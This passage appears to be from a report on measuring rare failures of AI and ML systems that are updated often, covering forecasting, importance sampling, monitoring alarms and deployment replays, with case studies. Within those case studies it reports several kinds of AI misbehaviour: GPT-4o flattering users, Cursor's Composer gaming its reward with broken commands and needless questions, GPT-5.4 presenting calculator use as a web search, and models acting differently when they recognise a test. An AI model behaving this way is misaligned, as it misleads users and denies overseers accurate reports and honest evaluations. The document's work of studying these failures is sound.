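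Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this kind of error in real messages from chatbot users that the dataset marks as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of messages, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

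A better forecasting method cannot solve this problem. Two checkers could give identical approval probabilities to every ordinary lethal prescription, yet one could approve half of the lethal doses for patients with the enzyme deficiency while the other approves almost none. Any method that uses only the ordinary scores must produce the same forecast for both, so it is badly wrong for at least one.

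### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model. They start with a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds and repeatedly split it at random into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set. Each time, they fit the line to the fit set, compare its forecast with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error. Training can reduce this error by lowering the scores of the rare kinds towards the line. For the checker, that would mean approving fewer lethal doses for patients with the enzyme deficiency, until the ordinary scores predicted the worst ones reasonably well.

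They tried this on a language model with instructions never to reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which means the typical error fell to about an eighth of its original size. Training the model simply to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

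The second experiment used an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, with trap-filled layouts making up about 0.15% of the total. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but this is weaker support for it because training the agent only on its task reduced the error by a factor of 15. When the researchers also applied a fixed correction to the forecasts, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for training only on the task.

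A model can become less safe even as forecasts of its failures become more accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any correction that works by raising a score. Training can also damage a model in ways the score does not measure. In early runs on the toxic messages, the model's replies collapsed. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible avoided this and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

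The score covers only the first word of a reply, so the model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

The method needs examples of the rare kind during training, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new sets of the same kinds of examples it was trained on. If the developer had enough prescriptions for patients with enzyme deficiency, the method could make the checker's failures on them predictable. It can't do this for newborns until the developer has collected some prescriptions for them.

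### Testing more often where failures are likely

A developer who suspects where the failures are can test those inputs more heavily and correct for the emphasis afterwards. This is importance sampling. It uses the same kind of weights as importance-weighted cross-validation, except that the developer chooses the test source deliberately. If cₜ is 1 when test t fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

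(1/n) Σ Wₜcₜ,

where the weight Wₜ is the frequency of that input in use divided by its frequency in the test.

Suppose the developer has a realistic simulator of prescriptions. One simulated prescription in 10,000 is for a certain cancer drug, and the checker lets through a lethal dose in 1% of those, which makes one lethal miss per million prescriptions overall. The developer runs 20,000 tests and devotes half of them to the cancer drug. The weight of these tests is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. They produce about 100 lethal misses, so the estimate is

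100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 1 in a million.

With 100 failures, the 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. A random test of 20,000 prescriptions would have had a 2% chance of containing at least one lethal miss.

But that interval is misleading unless the developer has another reason to think the checker is safe with all other drugs. Those drugs were covered by 10,000 tests, each with a weight of about 2, so one lethal miss among them would have added 100 in a million to the estimate. Even 10,000 tests without a lethal miss can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate.

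Schwarzer and Niekum worry instead that importance sampling, which works by causing many failures, may be dangerous even during a test if those failures are severe. This is hardly a concern for a simulated prescription, but it would be for an agent with access to real systems.

### Learning where to look

Usually nobody can name the dangerous inputs in advance. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried to predict them from failures recorded early in training, because an agent fails often at the start of training but rarely at the end. They trained a second network on these early failures to predict which starting conditions would make the finished agent fail.

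The experiments used two simulations, a racing car that should not hit the wall and a human figure that should not fall over. After fewer than 300,000 training attempts, the typical trained figure fell once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would therefore have needed more attempts than training did for a 95% chance of finding a single fall.

| Median or typical cost in test runs | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Saving |
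|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one crash of the car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Finding one fall of the figure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimating the car's crash rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimating the figure's fall rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Choosing tests selectively saves fewer tests when estimating a failure rate than when finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every way of failing. Uesato and colleagues estimated failure rates with importance sampling. In theory, the most efficient method samples each starting condition in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two conditions are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to fail, that one should be tested ten times as often.

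They also compared 50 versions of the walking figure saved during training. After 500,000 random tests, 36 had never fallen, so the researchers could not rank those 36. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version at least three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. For a developer choosing between candidate updates, finding a more reliable version may be more useful than knowing the failure rate itself.

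The approach assumes that the finished model's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, retested the predictor on a simulated car that learns to brake. In one set of ten searches, the predictor found a failure after 24 runs on average, compared with about 30,000 for random testing. But its performance depended heavily on the training run. The car did not improve steadily, so failures from an earlier stage sometimes predicted those of the final version poorly. The study is small, but weekly updates could cause the same problem.

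### Rare outputs of language models

Text is harder to search than the position of a simulated figure because a word can't be changed by a small amount. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often rare outputs occur, using three models small enough to check the estimates by brute force. They chose words that a model produces between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs for each source of inputs. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of the words even once.

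Two of the methods search for inputs that make the model produce the word, then apply importance weights. The main alternative, which involves no search, records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a word. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of those would produce the word. Combining the parts this way is valid only if they vary independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli objected to when engineers multiplied the failure rates of two programs.

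The search methods gave the best estimates, and all the methods did at least slightly better than a constant guess. But before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real developer would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. For the rarest words, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. Recombining activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for these words.

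Parulekar and Liu propose an adaptive search called multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of commoner ones. Applied to simulated prescriptions, it would start with 1,000 and keep the 100 on which the checker comes closest to a lethal miss. It would then make small changes to those until there are 1,000 again, none of them further from failure than the cut-off, and repeat. If the cut-off reaches an actual lethal miss after six rounds, the estimate is

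0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in a million.

The search works only if the checker gives a continuous score, since a pass/fail result would not show which 100 prescriptions to keep. The small changes must also preserve how common each kind of prescription is. Parulekar and Liu apply the changes to a model's activations instead of its text, which requires a statistical description of how activations normally vary. Where that description was wrong, some estimates were far too low.

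On average, their estimates were closer to the truth than those from recombined activations, but they also varied more from word to word. Which method is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they would be for lethal doses, the method that tends to overestimate is better.

All these results concern single words and inputs made of independently drawn text fragments, which look nothing like real conversations. Wu and Hilton stress that the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world.

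### Driverless cars in dangerous traffic

The most practical use of these ideas so far may be in testing driverless cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Mcity, the University of Michigan's driverless-car test centre, explains that the training leaves out long stretches when everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. The researchers also ran a real automated car on a test track, surrounded by simulated traffic.

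Feng and colleagues report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster while keeping the estimates correct on average. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If the same speed-up applied there, the distance would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

Such an estimate is correct for the simulated traffic. Mcity's simulations use data from junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time of AV*, a notice from a transport research centre that helped fund the work. A car could therefore pass every test and still handle mountain roads badly. The method is also less informative about failures that begin in calm conditions, such as a car braking hard for a shadow on an empty road.

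### When a search finds nothing

A long search without a failure sounds reassuring, but converting it into a failure rate requires two assumptions. One concerns where the search looked. Suppose the developer runs n tests with extra emphasis on high-risk inputs and all of them are clean. The rule of three limits the failure rate on the test source to 3/n. In use, the failures might all occur on the inputs that the search neglected most, so the bound on the failure rate there is

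W_max × 3/n,

where W_max is the largest weight. A search that tests some inputs more often than they occur must test others less often, so W_max is always more than 1. For the 20,000 tests with half devoted to the cancer drug, it is about 2, and the bound is 3 in 10,000. A random test of the same size would have given 1.5 in 10,000. A search that ignored all other drugs would give no bound at all.

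A focused search finds failures much faster than random testing, but when it finds none, it supports a weaker claim than random testing would, unless the developer can justify the choice of where to look. Even a thorough search can miss an input that causes a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. The trigger code that an attacker plants in the checker would be similarly hard to find.

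The second assumption is that the input model correctly describes which inputs occur in use and how often. Suppose one real prescription in 200,000 gives the cancer drug to a patient with the enzyme deficiency, but the simulator produces only one such case in ten million. Even a perfect estimate of the simulated failure rate would then understate the frequency of these deaths by a factor of 50. If the simulator never generates newborn patients, it cannot reveal any failures on them.

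### What to rerun after an update

Every number these methods produce describes only one version of the model, but the methods differ in how much of the work the developer can reuse for the next version.

| Method | Reusable after an update | What the developer must rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast | The test queries | All the scores and the line |
| Training for predictable failures | The training inputs | A check of the forecast on a large set with rare kinds, and the training if the forecast has got worse |
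| Importance sampling | The input model and the choice of where to look | All the tests |
| Learned failure predictor | The predictor, if the new version fails in similar ways | All the tests, and the predictor's training if the failures have moved |
| Accelerated driving tests | The traffic data | The drives with the new software |

The forecast is the easiest to repeat. Whether a dose is lethal doesn't change, so pharmacists need to label the 1,000 prescriptions only once. At a tenth of a second each, the checker can score them in under two minutes, which would fit even into Cursor's five-hour cycle. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use. But a weekly forecast from the same 1,000 prescriptions would miss the same rare kinds of prescription every week. Like any reused test set, it would also become less reliable if the developer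 used the results to adjust the model.

An importance sampling estimate stays correct on average even if the developer chose which inputs to oversample based on an older version, as long as every input on which the new version could fail still has some chance of appearing in the test. But any single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an update fixes the checker's problem with the cancer drug but introduces a lethal miss in one of every 100,000 prescriptions for other drugs. The true failure rate is now ten times higher than before the update. If the developer repeats the old test, in which half of the 20,000 prescriptions are for the cancer drug, there is a 90% chance that it finds no failures and the update looks like a complete success. In most of the remaining cases, the test finds one failure and the estimate is 100 in a million, which is ten times too high.

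Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler form of reuse, replaying situations that had caused failures earlier in training. This often found failures faster than random testing. For one of the five walking figures it found none, because the figure had learned to handle those situations while still falling in others. A fixed test of known dangerous prescriptions has the same limit, since passing it shows only that the old failures have not returned.

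Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, and the random tests can reveal failures in places where the old version had none. For the update in the example, 300,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of finding the new fault.

If only the mix of patients changes and the checker stays the same, the developer can reweight the old results, as with the kidney patients, instead of running new tests. For example, if a new clinic made prescriptions for the cancer drug five times as common, the estimate would rise from one in a million to five in a million.

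## Records and monitoring of deployed systems

After deploying a version, a developer can compare its test results with how it performs in use. A survey of many models can show how common a problem is, but it rarely explains why a particular model failed. One well-documented failure is enough to show that a set of checks can miss something, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

### How models age

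Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied what happens to models that nobody retrains. They collected 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They left out any dataset with abrupt changes. They fitted four standard types of model to each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs. In cross-validation at the time of training, every pair had an R² of 0.7 to 0.9, meaning the model accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

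They then simulated 20,000 deployments. For each one, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a random later date. They divided the squared error on the later data by the squared error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled.

Performance declined with age in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error stayed low but the gap between good and bad runs widened. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a penalised linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Some errors rose and fell over the year even though the data had no visible seasonal pattern. Neither a good cross-validation score nor stable data therefore indicated how long the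 score would remain accurate.

The 91% figure is less general than it sounds because airports and shares supplied 26 of the 32 datasets. It also does not separate small losses from large ones. The deployments were simulated from old records, so nobody was relying on the predictions. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle caution in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that the data may have become harder to predict. Random start dates average out a temporary difficult period, but not a steady trend. If a share price doubled, the same percentage error would produce four times the squared error, unless the analyst rescaled the prices.

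Vela and colleagues point out that retraining, the obvious remedy, requires a signal for when to retrain, a reliable automatic procedure and a constant supply of correct answers. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting or produce a worse model by chance. They report that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for reasons like these.

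*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) surveyed 36 publicly documented failures and found that 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks or months later. The sample is small and can only include failures that somebody eventually noticed. One of the categories is also silent by definition, which raises the figure. The survey is therefore weak evidence for any exact rate, but it shows that serious failures can occur while a monitoring system raises no alarm.

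### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

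The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, yet missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or 7% of those with sepsis.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the gap between claimed and measured accuracy came from how sepsis cases were labelled. Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes, and it dated the onset of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore score well by recognising sepsis that doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a stricter clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a doctor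 had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

No form of cross-validation on the same records would have exposed this problem, because every held-out fold has the same labels. The problem could arise even if the patients stayed the same. The model scored well partly by using traces of decisions that doctors had already made, as the chest X-ray network did when it relied on drains.

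Epic released an updated version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Each system had adjusted the new version to its own past patients before using it.

| Version and test | AUC |
|---|---|
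| First version, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| First version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Updated version, Epic's figures from three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Updated version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82–0.92 |

The first version's results varied so much between the four systems that the Michigan figure alone would have been a poor guide to the others. For the updated version, Epic's own figures were close to the independent ones, so internal validation can be accurate. However, the hospitals could confirm Epic's figures only by collecting their own results.

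The model also raised many false alarms despite a good AUC. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could have missed many more cases than it expected. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the updated version had an AUC of 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The second measure is closer to the situation of a doctor deciding how to respond to the latest score.

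Locking a model gives researchers time to find its faults, but those faults remain until someone replaces the model. More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. The comparison does not show that regular retraining would have been enough, since Epic changed the type of model and its methods as well as its parameters.

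### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of the incident.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. The developers rate the model's answers with several reward signals and adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they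 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares results from a small, randomly chosen group of users given the new version with results from the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results.

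The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured roughly what the new training signal rewarded. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a trial that counts ratings records an improvement. A larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem. The rule of three is barely relevant here because the failure was not rare. Testers noticed something wrong in ordinary conversations, but nobody had turned their unease into a measurement that could block the release.

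OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even this quick response came after many conversations.

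The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. These changes are sensible, but a test for sycophancy may not detect the next unexpected behaviour. Both accounts come from the company whose process failed, and neither includes the test scores.

### Products that retrain on live use

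Cursor's products retrain much more often than GPT-4o did. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. They illustrate its training with a simple reward: 0.75 points if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

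0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Under a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The company reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

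At 400 million requests a day, a version that serves every request for two hours handles about 33 million. A failure that occurs once in a million uses would happen about 33 times in that period, far more often than in any test the hospitals could run. But Cursor's data record whether a programmer accepted an edit, and a programmer might accept code with a security flaw, so even millions of uses reveal a rare failure only if someone recognises it.

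Jackson and colleagues checked each new version of Composer for regressions and also ran an A/B test. Edits made by the retrained version remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. These are Cursor's own figures, and they measure usefulness rather than safety.

The same post describes two ways in which Composer gained reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as bad results. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through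 monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users complain when the product fails them. This is plausible for an assistant that stops writing code, but less convincing for faults that users enjoy or cannot see, as the GPT-4o update shows. Their argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is one of the things a safety check should test.

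### Alarms that allow constant checking

The hospitals can monitor the prescription checker by comparing its recent errors with its errors in testing. But if they check every week, an ordinary statistical test will eventually raise a false alarm. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

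Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a remedy in 2022. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues explain and extend it in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). The remedy uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, however often someone checks. A crude version would allow a 2.5% chance of error at the first check and halve that allowance at each later check, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a more efficient bound that also adapts to how much the losses vary.

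Let U be an upper bound on the model's error in the original tests, Lₜ the lower bound on its average error in use up to time t, and ε the loss of accuracy that the hospitals will tolerate. The alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U + ε.

If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the hospitals check every hour for ten years. The guarantee requires independent observations and losses within fixed limits, but it does not depend on any assumption about how the patients change.

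This monitoring does not guarantee quick detection. It tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose U is 1.2%, ε is 0.5 points, and the checker's error jumps from 1% to 5% after 50 weeks. Even if pharmacists label every prescription and sampling error is negligible, the average will not pass U + ε, or 1.7%, for another 11 weeks. By then, the checker will have made nearly 90,000 more mistakes than at the old rate. The hospitals could restart the average with each new version, but they would have to divide the 5% allowance among all the restarts.

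Schirmer and colleagues extend the method to models that change in use. They study test-time adaptation, a form of uninterrupted learning in which a model adjusts its parameters to each batch of new inputs without being given the right answers. Its accuracy can fall almost to zero without any outward sign. Their alarm averages the losses of whichever version was running at each moment, as progressive validation does, and compares that average with the original model's error.

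Because such models receive no labels, the researchers also need a substitute for the losses. They use the model's own uncertainty, measured as one minus the probability it gives to its preferred answer. For simple right-or-wrong errors, the reasoning is a matter of counting. If a cut-off divides the answers into "sure" and "unsure", then

error rate = share unsure − share unsure but right + share sure but wrong.

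Schirmer and colleagues assume that the share of answers that are unsure but right is no larger in use than the same share on old labelled data plus the share that are sure but wrong in use. Substituting this into the equation gives

error rate ≥ share unsure in use − share unsure but right on old data.

Suppose 2.5% of the prescription checker's answers on the old prescriptions were correct but low-confidence, and 12% of its answers this month are low-confidence. Apart from sampling error, its error rate must be at least 9.5%. The alarm sounds even though no pharmacist has labelled any of the new prescriptions.

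The assumption can fail if a new ward makes the model uncertain about many prescriptions that it still gets right, which could cause a false alarm. For lethal doses, missed alarms are a greater danger. If a checker confidently approves the standard dose for a patient with an enzyme deficiency, it adds to the share of predictions that are confident but wrong. The lower bound remains valid but does not rise, so no alarm is raised. Adaptation can also make a model more confident overall. To keep the uncertainty measure informative, Schirmer and colleagues recompute the cut-off for each version on the old labelled data, but those data may include no patients with the deficiency. They report that the alarm reliably detected harmful declines across a range of datasets and adaptation methods, but these were declines in average performance.

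### How many failures come before the alarm

For rare failures, the size of the deployment largely determines how long detection takes. Suppose that the rate of lethal misses rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, and that someone recognises each miss immediately.

| Uses a day | Failures at the new rate | Average time until the third failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 a day | 7 hours |
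| 28,600, as in the hospitals | One every 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 10,000 | One every 10 days | 30 days |

The large system detects the change in failure rate sooner, but only after as many failures as the smaller one. If it takes three failures to distinguish the new rate from bad luck, each system must have three.

In practice, the hospitals might need more than three. At the old rate, they expect 0.2 lethal misses a week. An alarm set to sound at two misses in one week would have about a 60% chance of a false alarm within a year, while one set at three would have about a 6% chance. At the new rate of two misses a week, the three-miss alarm would take about three weeks on average to sound, and the checker would let through about six lethal doses in that time.

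Frequent updates leave less time to observe each version in use. If a system is used 10,000 times a day and updated weekly, a version that fails once in 100,000 uses would produce an average of only 0.7 failures before being replaced. About half of such versions would be replaced before failing at all. Combining the failures of successive versions would give only an average rate, which might not show which update caused the problem.

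Labels often arrive late. If the hospitals record harm within 30 days of a prescription, the first complete results for a new version arrive a month after its release, when they have already released four more. With a 30-day delay, about 300 failures occur before the first one is counted in the system with a million uses a day, and about three in the system with 10,000. The larger system loses its advantage in detection time because both systems have to wait a month for results.

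Other labels never arrive. If pharmacists review a random 1% of the prescriptions that the checker approves, they can expect to find one lethal miss in 50 weeks at the new rate, although the checker lets through about 100 in that time. A death caused by a miss may also be mistaken for the result of the patient's illness. The labels in the sepsis records depended on what doctors had noticed, so a monitoring system built on those records would have had the same defect as the model.

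### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it to a few users first and expanding only if the results are good. Suppose the system with a million uses a day sends 1% of its traffic to a new version. If that version fails about once in 100,000 uses and labels take 30 days to arrive, it causes about three failures before the first label arrives, instead of the 300 it would cause with all the traffic.

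The drawback is that the developer learns about failures slowly. The small group supplies 10,000 uses a day, so the developer needs 30 days of use to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, then another 30 days for the last labels to arrive. A two-month trial is too slow for weekly updates, and even more so for Cursor's cycle of a few hours. A one-day trial can catch a version that makes ordinary mistakes much more often, but it provides little evidence about lethal ones. The trial group must also resemble everyone else, including newborns.

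Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a failure. The developer must have kept that version, which is routine under versioned updating but requires deliberate snapshots when learning is uninterrupted. Restoring it also takes time. OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours, long enough for ten more failures in a system that fails ten times a day. The old version may also have become less suitable, for example because it never learned about the dialysis patients who arrived after its release. Anything the faulty version wrote to a memory or added to the training data remains unless someone removes it.

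Monitoring, staged release and rollback address failures only after they occur in use. This is acceptable if early failures are tolerable or recoverable. For example, a programmer can reject a bad suggestion, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose before the patient takes it. Monitoring is not enough if the first failure would kill someone, because it can at best prevent later failures.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by running a new version silently alongside the old one, so that the new version's answers affect nobody. Epic's first sepsis model ran silently in the four health systems after its successor took over the alerts. The hospitals could have a new checker score all 200,000 prescriptions in a week while the old one kept issuing the alarms. They would still need labels to find the new checker's mistakes, and they would not see how staff react to its alarms.

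### Replaying real conversations

Chatbot developers can do something similar with past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The candidate model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and separate language-model graders counted instances of 20 known kinds, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations to check the forecasts based on the simulated replies.

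OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in use, although they had changed the forecasting method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

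The replays were most useful when behaviour changed. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, was right in 7 of the 13.

However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts failed one of the tests that the researchers had set in advance. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Many rates had barely changed, and for those the errors in the simulated replays were larger than the change itself. The forecasts were closer than the previous model's rates for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

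The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that neither the model nor the source of the conversations differed. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

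Replays also help with models that behave differently in tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of conventional tests. This is good evidence that replays look realistic to the model, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves identically in both settings.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased agent repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past tool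 responses, among other aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's records, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. An independent auditor could use WildChat to detect a large change, but probably not a small one.

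A forecast can look accurate even if the graders overlook a harm, because the same graders measured behaviour before and after the release, and the harm would be missing from both figures. The automated audit might have detected GPT-4o's flattery, but the experiments did not test this. A replay also covers only one reply, while the damage from a sycophantic model may build up over a long conversation.

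The number of examples again limits how well the method can detect rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to replay risky conversations more often. They acknowledge that this would not be enough if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, because the old conversations may contain no request that leads to the new failure.

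## What regulators and safety standards accept as evidence

The maker of an aircraft system or a medical device must satisfy a regulator, which has to decide whether evidence about one version of a model also applies to the next. European aviation guidance covers only models that have stopped learning. American rules for medical devices let a manufacturer change a device if it specified the changes and their tests in advance. The EU's AI Act lets a high-risk system keep learning under continuing oversight.

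### Freezing the model before approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance isn't binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval. It covers only models that learn offline and are "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes online learning, in which a model keeps learning during use, so a company whose navigation aid adjusts its own weights in flight has no such guidance to follow.

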